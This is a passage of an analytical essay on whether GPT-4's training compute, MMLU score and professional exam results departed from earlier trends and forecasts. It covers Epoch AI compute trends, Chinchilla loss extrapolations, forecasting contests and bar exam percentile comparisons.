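| GPT-3 | release | 1.5 to 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 0.7 to 1.4 times |
| GPT-3 | end of training | 0.9 to 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.4 to 2.4 times |
| PaLM | release | 0.9 to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1.9 to 2.3 times |
| PaLM | end of training | 0.5 to 0.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.8 to 4.2 times |

The last row is the strongest case for a break. In that row, GPT-4 is about four times larger than predicted, and even the low end of its interval is about one and a half times the prediction. But this result depends on two choices that both favour a break.

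Dating GPT-4 by the end of its training also affects whether it fits forecasts of the number of large models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) used a statistical model to estimate retrospectively how many models exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in each year. The actual count was zero in 2022, when the 90% interval included only zero, and four in 2023, when the interval extended to five. Both counts are within the intervals if GPT-4 is dated by its 2023 release. Moving it to 2022 would raise that year's count to one, which is outside the interval.

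Release dates are still the fairer basis for comparing GPT-4 with Epoch AI's trend, because the group used them to fit it. Shifting GPT-4 alone by seven months, to its training date, would be inconsistent because the other models would keep their release dates. A consistent comparison by training date would need those dates for every frontier model, and developers rarely publish them.

### Did GPT-4 shape the trend it seems to follow?

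There is an obvious objection to the retrodiction from GPT-3. Epoch AI's data run to May 2024, so the fitted trend includes GPT-4 itself.

GPT-4 has little direct effect on the fitted growth rate. Suppose 40 frontier models were spread evenly from January 2018 to May 2024, with training compute growing by exactly a factor of 4.2 a year. Adding a March 2023 run with ten times the compute predicted by that trend would raise the fitted growth only to a factor of about 4.3 a year. GPT-4 was much closer to the trend than that.

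The analysts' choices are a bigger concern, because other reasonable choices would have given a different prediction. Epoch AI already knew roughly how large GPT-4 was by May 2024, when it chose a definition of the frontier, left out the two AlphaGo systems and took GPT-3 as the starting point. It gives sensible reasons for these choices, and there is no sign that it made them to get a good match.

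In one test of whether GPT-4 fit the trend, Epoch AI used data from before GPT-3. Up to June 2020, training compute had grown by a factor of 3.2 a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Extending those rates from GPT-3 gives a range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. GPT-4 is well inside that range, but the test is weak because the top of the range is nearly nine times the bottom. A run half or twice the size of GPT-4's would also have passed.

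Trends published before GPT-4's release are a stricter test. Sevilla and colleagues published two in February 2022, using an early version of what became Epoch AI's database. One was that training compute for all the models they studied since 2010 had doubled every 5.6 months. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at that rate gives 2.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023, almost exactly what Epoch AI later estimated for GPT-4.

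Their other trend covered only large-scale models, whose training compute had doubled every 9.9 months since late 2015. Extrapolating it gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for GPT-4, less than a sixth of the estimated compute. Even the fastest growth within the trend's error range gives 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the low end of the interval around GPT-4's estimate, so on this evidence GPT-4 broke this trend.

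Although GPT-4 was certainly a large-scale model, the published large-scale trend is a weak basis for judging it. Sevilla and colleagues fitted that trend to only 16 models, which they first picked out by intuition, and they warned that its apparent slowness might be noise. PaLM, released two months after their paper, already used about 1.7 times as much training compute as the same growth rate gives when extended from GPT-3. It is therefore more likely that the published line was too flat, partly because it began with the AlphaGo systems, than that GPT-4 departed from a well-established trend.

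Other published growth rates differed even more. According to Sevilla and colleagues, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI found in 2018 that compute was doubling every 3.4 months, which implies about 940-fold growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Lyzhov argued that growth then stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years, which implies less than threefold growth over the same period. The actual growth was about 67-fold.

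In *GPT-4 Predictions*, Stephen McAleese forecast that GPT-4's training would use 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which implies growth of about 2.8 times a year from GPT-3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used nearly four times as much. The size of the run could therefore surprise a careful forecaster, though one forecast doesn't establish what the field as a whole expected.

### Looking for a jump among language models

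If GPT-4 had started a new trend, later models should also sit above the old trend line. Epoch AI tested for such a change by comparing a straight line with a line that bends, a line that breaks and restarts at a different level, and a curve that steepens continuously. It scored them with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra adjustable numbers, with lower scores being better.

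For all notable language models since June 2017, the straight line scored best. The best place for a break was November 2022, the month OpenAI launched ChatGPT and four months before GPT-4. The line with a break scored 12 points worse than the straight one and won in only 35% of the random samples. The data contain almost no information about a break at that point, since its date could have been anywhere from January 2018 to November 2023, and growth after it anywhere from 4 to nearly 10,000 times a year.

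The evidence is clearer for the ten largest language models. Lines with a bend or a break scored about 15 points better than a straight line, and the bend and the break both fell in June 2020, just after GPT-3. The range of plausible dates for a break ended in February 2022, more than a year before GPT-4 came out, so if one OpenAI model marks a change in how much compute language models use, it is GPT-3.

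In these tests, Epoch AI required at least ten models on each side of any change, which makes a change near the end of the data hard to find, and GPT-4 came out only 14 months before the end. The tests also can't detect a single oversized run if no similar runs followed it, because they compare long stretches of the trend.

### The largest runs since GPT-4

Later models help with both problems. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, so the May 2024 trend could not have included it. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and is more confident in this figure than in the one for GPT-4. Extending growth of 4 to 5 times a year from GPT-3 gives between 2.2 and 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for February 2025, so Grok-3 fits the trend as well as GPT-4 does.

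The training compute of the largest runs grew about 5 times a year from GPT-4 to Grok-3, slightly faster than the 4.5 times a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If GPT-4 had been a one-off jump above the trend, the record should have grown more slowly afterwards while the trend caught up. This is probably the best evidence that the size of GPT-4's run was ordinary for its date, although it rests on a few record-holders.

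Training compute grew much more slowly for the models that people considered best. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5 times a year would have multiplied compute by 56 over that period. Developers had found large gains from extra training after the main run, especially training in step-by-step reasoning, which at first needed little compute. Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary and thought OpenAI would return to larger runs with GPT-6.

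Epoch AI's estimate of the trend has barely changed. *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5 times a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. Epoch AI now counts only the five largest models at any time as the frontier, down from ten as recently as July 2026, but its earlier tests suggest that this makes little difference to the growth rate.

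It is less clear whether the largest runs are still growing that fast. In September 2026, the largest run known to Epoch AI was Grok 4, a 2025 model trained with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, hardly more than Grok-3. Even at fourfold growth a year, the record would have passed 4 × 10²⁷ by then. Either growth has slowed sharply, or companies have done larger runs without revealing enough for outsiders to estimate their compute, as OpenAI did at first with GPT-4.

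Chip supply is one reason to expect training compute to grow more slowly eventually. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. For training runs to grow faster than that, companies must use a larger share of their chips for each run or train for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 if developers stop extending them.

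## MMLU and similar tests against extrapolations from compute

GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU. The best-documented outside forecast, made a month before the release, was 78.9%. It was based on a guess at GPT-4's training compute that was only about a quarter of what GPT-4 probably used. With better inputs, the same method produces a forecast much closer to the real score, though small changes to the method can produce forecasts anywhere from 79% to 94%. On four other language tests, GPT-4 was on trend on average. Its MMLU score was therefore not clearly high for its compute, although it surprised some people who had based their forecasts on date.

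### The scores

MMLU draws its questions from sources such as practice papers for American school and graduate exams. When it came out in September 2020, most models did little better than guessing, and GPT-3 scored 44%. The usual figure for human experts is 89.8%, which Ajeya Cotra explains in *Language models surprised us* (2023) corresponds to the 95th percentile of human test takers in each subject.

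OpenAI set GPT-4's results on MMLU and similar tests beside the best earlier ones.

| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Best earlier language model | Best earlier system of any kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 86.4% | 70.0% | 70.7% | 75.2% |
| ARC (school science) | 96.3% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 86.5% |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 95.3% | 85.5% | 84.2% | 85.6% |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 87.5% | 81.6% | 85.1% | 85.1% |
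| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 80.9 | 64.1 | 70.8 | 88.4 |

The "language model" column covers models given only a few worked examples before answering, while the last column also includes systems trained or built for the specific test. DROP's score gives partial credit.

Google's PaLM and models derived from it held the earlier records on MMLU. PaLM scored 69.3%. U-PaLM, which Google made by training PaLM further with a different objective and about 0.1% more compute, scored 70.7%. Flan-PaLM, a version fine-tuned on many kinds of task, scored 75.2%. GPT-4 scored 11 points higher than Flan-PaLM without any tuning for the test.

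Some of the comparisons slightly favour GPT-4. OpenAI showed it 25 worked examples on ARC, where PaLM had eight, and three on DROP, where PaLM had one. On MMLU, every model in the table had five. OpenAI ran these tests on the base model, before training it with human feedback, so the feedback can't explain the scores.

Leaked test questions could inflate benchmark scores. OpenAI checked for them and found that parts of another benchmark, BIG-bench, had accidentally got into the training data, so it left BIG-bench out of its results. It also had MMLU machine-translated into other languages, and in 24 of the 26 tested, GPT-4 beat the best earlier score in English. A model that had only memorised the English questions would probably not do that, though knowledge of an answer might carry over from one language to another. GPT-4's 92.0% on GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a poor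 guide to what compute can do, because OpenAI deliberately included part of that test's training set in GPT-4's training data.

When scores are close to 100%, error rates show differences between models more clearly than accuracy does. GPT-4's error rate on ARC was 3.7%, three-quarters lower than PaLM's 14.8%. On WinoGrande, its error rate was 12.5%, only about a sixth lower than PaLM's 14.9%.

### From compute to loss

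An extrapolation from compute to a test score usually goes through loss. The standard formula for the first step comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens each, and fitted a curve to the results:

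loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The constant 1.69 is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have. The middle term is the penalty for having a finite network, and the last is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the sum is

1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 = 2.002

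About four-fifths of GPT-3's avoidable loss came from the data term. OpenAI had built a large network and given it too little to read.

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens. The best split is where a small shift either way would raise the loss. For this formula, both N and D should grow roughly as the square root of compute. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the algebra and shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale because the two exponents are nearly equal. If a developer keeps to the best split, the avoidable loss shrinks in proportion to C^−0.15, so ten times the compute removes about 30% of it.

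Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training Chinchilla using the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the formula, this change lowered the loss by less than 3%, from 1.993 to 1.937, but the MMLU score rose from 60.0% to 67.5%.

That result is a reason for caution in judging GPT-4. Two models from one laboratory, trained with equal compute within months of each other, differed by 7.5 points on MMLU, the same as the gap between GPT-4's score and the forecast. Much more compute can also raise the score only slightly. PaLM, which had 540 billion parameters but was trained on only 780 billion tokens, used more than four times Chinchilla's compute and scored less than two points higher.

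### A forecast from before the release

*GPT-4 Predictions*, published by Stephen McAleese in February 2023, first estimated GPT-4's training compute from hardware. It assumed 2,000 to 15,000 A100 chips, each doing 160 trillion operations a second, running for one to six months. A simulation over those ranges gave a median of 5.63 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with the middle half of the outcomes between 3.2 × 10²⁴ and 9.7 × 10²⁴. The upper figure is less than half the usual estimate for GPT-4.

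McAleese then divided the compute between parameters and data. Sam Altman had said that GPT-4 would not be much bigger than GPT-3, and the tables by Hoffmann and colleagues pointed to a similar size, so McAleese chose 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. With these values, the formula gives a loss of 1.873.

McAleese converted loss to an MMLU score by drawing a straight line through the results of five earlier models. The line's values, recalculated here from the published points, show how well it fits those results.

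| Model | Loss from the formula | MMLU score | Value on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2.134 | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| GPT-3 | 2.002 | 43.9% | 52.6% |
| Gopher | 1.993 | 60.0% | 54.4% |
| Chinchilla | 1.934 | 67.6% | 66.6% |
| PaLM | 1.924 | 69.3% | 68.5% |
| GPT-4 | 1.873 (forecast) | 86.4% | 78.9% |

GPT-J is a small open model with 6 billion parameters. Chinchilla's loss differs slightly from the 1.937 above because McAleese assumed 1.5 trillion tokens. On the line, the MMLU score falls by about two points for every 0.01 increase in loss. The line can't closely fit both GPT-3 and Gopher, because the formula gives them almost the same loss but they scored 16 points apart.

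McAleese reviewed the forecast in *Retrospective on 'GPT-4 Predictions' After the Release of GPT-4* (McAleese, 2023), which gives the prediction as 79.4% instead of 78.9%. McAleese put the error at 8.1% of the true score and called the prediction fairly accurate. A reader objected that McAleese should have compared the predicted and actual shares of wrong answers. The forecast had GPT-4 missing 20.6% of the questions, and it missed 13.6%, so McAleese had predicted about 50% more errors than it made. McAleese replied that GPT-3's 43.9% was the starting point, and that nobody could have been sure beforehand that GPT-4 would come so close to the ceiling.

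Both descriptions are correct, and the choice between them affects how surprising the result looks. On a straight line in percentage points, a rise from 79% to 86% counts the same as a rise from 49% to 56%, although the first removes a third of the remaining errors and the second only about a seventh.

### The same line with better inputs

McAleese blamed the shortfall partly on having ignored advances in method. The compute guess may be explanation enough. The leaked figures of 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens give

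1.69 + 0.052 + 0.087 = 1.830

and at that loss the five-model line reads 88%, slightly above GPT-4's real score. The table below repeats the exercise with other assumptions. Apart from the first row, the predictions are new arithmetic, not McAleese's.

| Assumption | Predicted MMLU |
|---|---|
| McAleese's original inputs | 78.9% |
| Leaked parameters and tokens | 88% |
| The same, scaled to the low end of Epoch AI's compute interval | 83% |
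| The same, scaled to the high end | 91% |
| Leaked parameters, but only 6.5 trillion tokens | 84% |
| All 1.8 trillion parameters instead of the active ones | 93% |
| Leaked inputs, line fitted without GPT-J | 94% |
| Leaked inputs, unrounded constants in the loss formula | 85% |
| Leaked inputs, constants from a later refit | 79% |
| Straight from compute to score, without loss | 88% |

In the two rows for Epoch AI's interval, parameters and tokens change in equal proportion. GPT-4's 86.4% is inside that range, so no extra cause is needed to explain the score under the original formula.

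A small part of the original miss came from McAleese's choice of 175 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens, which together require 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than the forecast's own compute budget. Using the whole budget would have raised the prediction to between 80% and 81%. The low compute guess can account for most of the remaining six points.

Nearly four-fifths of the improvement in loss comes from the extra tokens, but the leaked token count is uncertain and includes repeated text. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to training runs that never repeated data. Repeated text presumably lowers loss less than new text would, and the row with 6.5 trillion tokens shows the extreme case in which it doesn't lower loss at all.

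The parameter count has the opposite problem. The formula describes ordinary networks, not mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts model has more capacity than an ordinary network with the same number of active parameters, but it should not perform as well as an ordinary network of its full size. The prediction for GPT-4 as the leak describes it would then be between 88% and 93%, and the real score would be a little below the prediction.

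### How much the line can bear

Removing one small model, GPT-J, changes the result by six points. GPT-J's 27.3% is barely better than guessing, and near that floor a model can be much less skilled but score only slightly lower. McAleese's review mentions that the AI company Anthropic found this pattern in the GPT-3 family, where MMLU scores rose very slowly up to about 10 billion parameters and faster after that. Including a model from the flat part makes the line too shallow for the larger models, but leaving it out gives a steeper line through only four points, two of which are GPT-3 and Gopher.

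The straight line must also fail at high scores. It passes 100% on MMLU at roughly 44 times GPT-4's compute and reaches 116% at a loss of 1.69, the formula's value for perfect prediction. Real scores have to level off before the line reaches 100%, and they may already have been doing so at GPT-4's compute. If so, the line would predict too high a score for GPT-4, and its actual 86.4% would be more impressive than it looks here.

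Then there are the constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) recovered the original ones to more decimal places (1.6934 for the floor and exponents of 0.3392 and 0.2849), and found that the extra precision in the data exponent made a big difference to the fit. It also refitted the formula to 240 data points from the original experiments and got

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

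The refit's floor and data exponent both differ significantly from those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Its penalty for limited data shrinks faster as the data grow, so GPT-4 gains less from its 13 trillion tokens. Recalculating the losses of all five models with the refit's constants and redrawing the line gives a predicted score of 79% for GPT-4. With the same constants, McAleese's inputs would have given 73%. The better inputs therefore remove a little under half of the gap between the predicted and actual scores, leaving GPT-4 about seven points above the line.

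This is the most serious challenge to the idea that compute explains the whole score. The refit describes the original experiments better, which is a reason to prefer it, but it may not describe GPT-4 better. The experiments stopped at about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. According to the leak, GPT-4 has 17 times as many active parameters and was trained on 26 times as many tokens. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the formula by fitting it to smaller runs and predicting larger ones. The formula predicted poorly, and its errors grew as the gap in compute widened.

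The losses in these calculations are also hypothetical, because the formula gives the loss that a model the size of PaLM or GPT-4 would have had if DeepMind had trained it on its own data. Loss depends on the text used to measure it and on how a model splits text into tokens, so figures from different companies are rarely comparable. McAleese tried to check the forecast against the one loss that OpenAI published, about 1.2 bits per word on the company's own code, and converted it to 1.73 in the formula's units. That conversion was done in the wrong direction, and the correct figure is about 0.83. Neither number can test the forecast, since computer code is a different kind of text from the web pages and books that make up most training data.

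The five models scatter around McAleese's line by about six points. With so few models, a standard 90% prediction interval around the forecast of 78.9% extends 19 points on each side, from 60% to 98%. GPT-4's score was well inside that range, so it didn't break this trend, even with the uncorrected compute figure.

### Four more tests

Lukas Finnveden, who had been extrapolating language-model scores since before PaLM, used more benchmarks and a better-suited curve. He had tried the approach on PaLM in *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"* (2022). For each group of tests, he rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as zero and his estimate of the highest possible score counted as one. He then fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of GPT-3 models of several sizes. This kind of curve rises slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near one.

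PaLM scored above the curve on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, and on the curve for common sense and reading. It scored below the curve on filling in missing words, pronoun puzzles and factual questions. Its average was almost exactly on trend, but Finnveden didn't want to rely much on that because the weighting of the tests was arbitrary. He also pointed out that two years of better methods should have put PaLM above the old curve.

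In May 2023 he added GPT-4. This time he fitted the curves to both GPT-3 and PaLM, and placed the models using Hoffmann and colleagues' formula instead of OpenAI's older scaling law. For GPT-4 he used Epoch AI's compute estimate, rounded to 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and assumed that OpenAI had split that compute between parameters and data optimally according to the formula. OpenAI had published results for only four of the more than 20 tests in his collection.

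| Test | GPT-4's score | Against Finnveden's curve |
|---|---|---|
| ARC | 96.3% | above |
| HellaSwag | 95.3% | as expected |
| WinoGrande | 87.5% | below |
| DROP | 80.9 | below |

The average was again right on trend. Finnveden thought GPT-4 might actually have been slightly below trend, since he would have expected better methods and fine-tuning to make it perform like a model with more compute. His point about methods is sound, but fine-tuning is less relevant because OpenAI used the base model for these tests. The larger number of worked examples may also have helped GPT-4 on ARC, the only test where it beat the curve.

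The extrapolation was very noisy, as Finnveden said. All four tests were nearly solved, so the results depend on the assumed maximum score. If 5% of WinoGrande's questions have wrong or ambiguous answers, for example, then 87.5% is much closer to the best possible score than it looks. Finnveden had written in 2022 that harder tests such as MMLU would be more informative, but his GPT-3 data didn't include MMLU.

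Placing the older models on the compute axis involved guesswork too. OpenAI had trained every size of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, and the smaller ones probably didn't make good use of so much text. Finnveden therefore estimated their position indirectly, from the loss that OpenAI had measured. The direct and indirect methods give results that differ by a factor of about four in equivalent compute for the smallest models and 1.6 for GPT-3 itself. An error of that kind at the lower end changes the slope of the whole curve.

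Ethan Caballero, a machine-learning researcher, argued that S-shaped curves do not extrapolate neural network performance accurately. He recommended a "broken neural scaling law" instead, a formula that smoothly joins several power laws. This lets the pace of a model's progress change at some scale without forcing the rest of the curve to be symmetrical.

Finnveden worried that his data were too noisy for Caballero's flexible formula, because the last few points largely determine its forecast and his varied a lot. He did find Caballero's underlying idea plausible, that how fast models first improve on guessing may reveal little about how fast they approach the maximum score. As a compromise, he suggested fitting a single power law only to models that had passed about half of the possible score. Caballero replied by pointing to the instructions for fitting his formula, and neither of them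 published a refitted version for GPT-4 in that exchange. If Caballero was right, "on trend" means only that GPT-4's results matched one convenient curve.

The same doubt applies to McAleese's line, where GPT-J plays the part of the model that has barely left the floor.

### Forecasts by date

Other people forecast the best MMLU score on a given date without extrapolating from compute. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned such forecasts in August 2021 from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. The forecasts were for the end of June in each of the next four years, and each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000.

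*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results, and the forecasts were poor. The forecasters had expected 57.1% on MMLU by June 2022, but Chinchilla had reached 67.5%, far out in the tail of their predictions. MMLU scores were therefore already well above these forecasts before GPT-4 existed.

Steinhardt then made his own forecast for 30 June 2023 in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022). He estimated that the record had been rising by 1.2 points a month and guessed that progress would slow to three-quarters of that pace, or 10.8 points a year. He started from 74.2% instead of Chinchilla's 67.5% because Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM trained on mathematical writing, was much better at the science subjects. He thought somebody would probably combine the two models' strengths. Adding a year's progress to that starting point gave 85%, while a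 separate count of easy improvements gave about 79%. After allowing for an 18% chance that no record-breaking language model would appear, he settled on a median of 82%.

| Forecast for 30 June 2023 | Median |
|---|---|
| Hypermind, as of July 2022 | 72.5% |
| Steinhardt, 17 July 2022 | 82% |
| Metaculus, July 2022 | about 83% |
| Result (GPT-4) | 86.4% |

The median forecast from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, comes from a reader's comment on *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*. Steinhardt described the Metaculus forecast as very similar to his own. He gave a one in four chance of a score above 89%, so 86.4% was well within the range he expected. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023), he put that score at the 66th percentile of his forecast. The score was far outside Hypermind's distribution, even though Hypermind's forecasters had until mid-August 2022 to finalize their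 forecasts and could have read his reasoning.

Hypermind's miss is weaker evidence of a real surprise than it seems. In July 2022, Steinhardt pointed out that its median forecast was below the 74.2% he got by combining two existing models. Flan-PaLM passed that median in October, five months before GPT-4. The website also limited how uncertain a forecaster could be. Eli Lifland, who took part in the first round, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit had kept the 2022 MMLU result out of his 90% range. Another participant had learned GPT-4's score months before the public and skipped the MMLU question for that reason, so the forecast did not reflect that person's knowledge.

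GPT-4 also arrived three and a half months before the deadline. By mid-March 2023, the record would have risen from 74.2% in July 2022 to about 81% at Steinhardt's slower pace, or about 84% at the full pace. GPT-4 scored two to five points above those figures, which put it somewhat ahead of the extrapolation. That gap is small for a record that moves in jumps, as when Chinchilla added 7.5 points to Gopher's record in under four months.

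Forecasters who looked further ahead were also too cautious. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in general forecasting, predicted the best MMLU score in 2024. By August 2023, Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the best score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Cotra concluded from these contests and from surveys that language models had surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, but noted that researchers' benchmark forecasts had improved after the first round.

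Steinhardt had expected the gains on MMLU to come mainly from general improvements to language models, not from work aimed at the test. He later thought this was right, but that he had slightly underestimated how much scale would help. GPT-4 scored 86.4% without step-by-step prompting or looking up outside documents, both of which he had listed as possible sources of improvement. If most of the gain came from scale, a forecast by date could be too low simply because OpenAI had trained a larger model than the forecaster expected by then.

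## School and professional exams: a large jump without an earlier trend line

GPT-4's exam results attracted far more attention than its MMLU score. Many were much higher than GPT-3.5's, but they can't show that GPT-4 broke a compute trend, because nobody had established one for these exams and OpenAI compared GPT-4 with only one earlier model. The most famous result, a bar exam score in the top tenth of test takers, also came from comparing GPT-4 with an unusually weak group.

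### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI used either recent official papers or practice exams from study guides it bought. It didn't explain why it chose these exams. For most multiple-choice sections, it obtained two papers, adjusted its method on one and ran the model once on the other for the final score. Each prompt included solved questions, and the model had to write an explanation before choosing an answer. The model got one attempt at each written question, and one or two paid graders marked the formal essays. OpenAI then used public scoring guides to work out overall scores and percentiles.

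| Exam | GPT-3.5 (percentile) | GPT-4 (percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam, out of 400 | 213 (10th) | 298 (90th) |
| LSAT, 120 to 180 | 149 (40th) | 163 (88th) |
| SAT reading and writing, out of 800 | 670 (87th) | 710 (93rd) |
| SAT mathematics, out of 800 | 590 (70th) | 700 (89th) |
| GRE quantitative, out of 170 | 147 (25th) | 163 (80th) |
| GRE writing, out of 6 | 4 (54th) | 4 (54th) |
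| AP Calculus BC, out of 5 | 1 (0 to 7th) | 4 (43rd to 59th) |
| AP Chemistry, out of 5 | 2 (22nd to 46th) | 4 (71st to 88th) |
| AP English Literature, out of 5 | 2 (8th to 22nd) | 2 (8th to 22nd) |
| AMC 10, out of 150 | 36 (10th to 19th) | 30 (6th to 12th) |

The SAT, GRE and LSAT are admission tests for American universities, graduate schools and law schools. AP exams follow advanced high-school courses, and the AMC 10 is a school mathematics contest.

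The gains were uneven. On six of the 15 AP exams, GPT-4 got the same mark as GPT-3.5. On three of those (art history, environmental science and psychology), GPT-3.5 already had the top mark of 5, so GPT-4 had no room to improve. It did have room on the other three, but both models got a 2 on each of the two English exams and a 4 on world history.

Some of the improvement came from GPT-4's ability to read images. When a multiple-choice question included a graph or diagram, OpenAI gave GPT-3.5 a meaningless file name in place of the image. On the quantitative section of the GRE, GPT-4 scored 163 with the images and 157 without them, so the images account for six of the 16 points by which it beat GPT-3.5. Without the images, GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on AP Microeconomics and AP US History.

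### Why there was no line to break

Fitting a compute trend requires scores on the same test from several models with known compute. Most of these exams have scores for only two models, and OpenAI has not disclosed the compute for either. A straight line passes through any two points, so even exact compute figures wouldn't show whether GPT-4 was unusual.

The multiple-choice half of the bar exam comes closest to having an earlier trend line. In *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (2024), Katz, Bommarito and colleagues gave the same questions to GPT-4 and several earlier OpenAI models. Three small models got between 8.5% and 23.9% right, no better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3 got 34.2%, two versions of GPT-3.5 got 45.1% and 49.2%, and GPT-4 got 75.7%.

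Among the models that beat guessing, only GPT-3 and GPT-4 have usable compute figures. On a logarithmic compute axis, a line between their scores rises by about 23 points for each tenfold increase. The better version of GPT-3.5 would lie on that line if its training had taken about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, between four and five times GPT-3's total. If it took less, a line from GPT-3 through GPT-3.5 would be steeper and would predict a higher score than GPT-4 achieved, whereas if it took more, GPT-4 would beat the prediction.

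The one forecast for the bar exam wasn't based on compute. In *GPT Takes the Bar Exam*, Bommarito and Katz (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 scored 50.3% on an earlier practice exam with their best prompt, well above what they had expected. They thought it quite possible that a language model would pass within 18 months, and GPT-4 did so about three months later. They based their forecast on "anecdotal evidence" about GPT-4 and Bloom, a family of open models.

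### How percentiles enlarge the jump

GPT-4 scored 85 points higher than GPT-3.5 on the bar exam's 400-point scale. That is about a fifth of the scale, but by OpenAI's figures it was a rise of 80 percentile points. Many people's scores fall near the middle, so a fairly small gain can move a test taker past a large share of the others. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) gives approximate score-to-percentile conversions for four groups of test takers.

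| Bar exam score | February test takers | July test takers | First-time test takers | People who passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 5th | 2nd | 3rd | 0 |
| 240 | 17th | 8th | 9th | 0 |
| 260 | 44th | 27th | 22nd | 0 |
| 280 | 73rd | 48th | 41st | 15th |
| 300 | 90th | 70th | 64th | 48th |
| 320 | 98th | 90th | 82nd | 74th |
| 340 | above 99th | 99th | 93rd | 90th |

Suppose four successive models scored 220, 260, 300 and 340. Among July test takers, they would rank at the 2nd, 27th, 70th and 99th percentiles. The largest rise, 43 percentile points, would come between the second and third models. An analyst looking only at percentiles could mistake that rise for a break in the trend, even though the score rose by 40 points each time.

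Changing the prompt alone can shift the percentile a lot. Martínez found that GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice questions right with a bare instruction and 79.5% with a detailed prompt and worked examples, or about the 70th and 95th percentiles among July test takers. That 8.6-point gap is about a third of the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on these questions, so anyone fitting a trend would have to keep the prompt constant.

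Gains near the top of a distribution look smaller when measured in percentiles. GPT-4 scored 40 points more than GPT-3.5 on SAT reading and writing but rose only six percentile points, because GPT-3.5 was already at the 87th percentile.

### The "90th percentile" claim

OpenAI gave no source for GPT-4's bar exam percentile, though it gave sources for the other percentiles. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez found a possible source in a footnote to an early draft by Katz and colleagues, who had used a chart from one recent exam. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), that was the Illinois exam of February 2019.

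Most people who take the bar exam in February failed it the previous July, and they tend to score much lower than July test-takers. In Illinois, the median score was about 264 in February, compared with 282 in July. GPT-4's score of 298 is at about the 68th percentile on the state's July 2018 chart.

About 23% of July test takers nationally are also repeating the exam, so Martínez estimated a separate score distribution for first-time test takers. Martínez assumed a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, twice the official first-timer mean for the multiple-choice half, and worked out the spread from the pass mark and pass rate in New York. The resulting percentiles put GPT-4 ahead of 62% of first-time test takers. They imply a standard deviation of about 35 points, so GPT-4 scored about 0.3 standard deviations above the mean.

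Martínez then compared GPT-4 only with people who had passed. About 31% of first-time test takers score below 270, the most common pass mark. Without them, the share that GPT-4 beats is

(62 − 31) ÷ (100 − 31) ≈ 45%

The paper's abstract gives 48%, but that figure matches a score of 300, not 298.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
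| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

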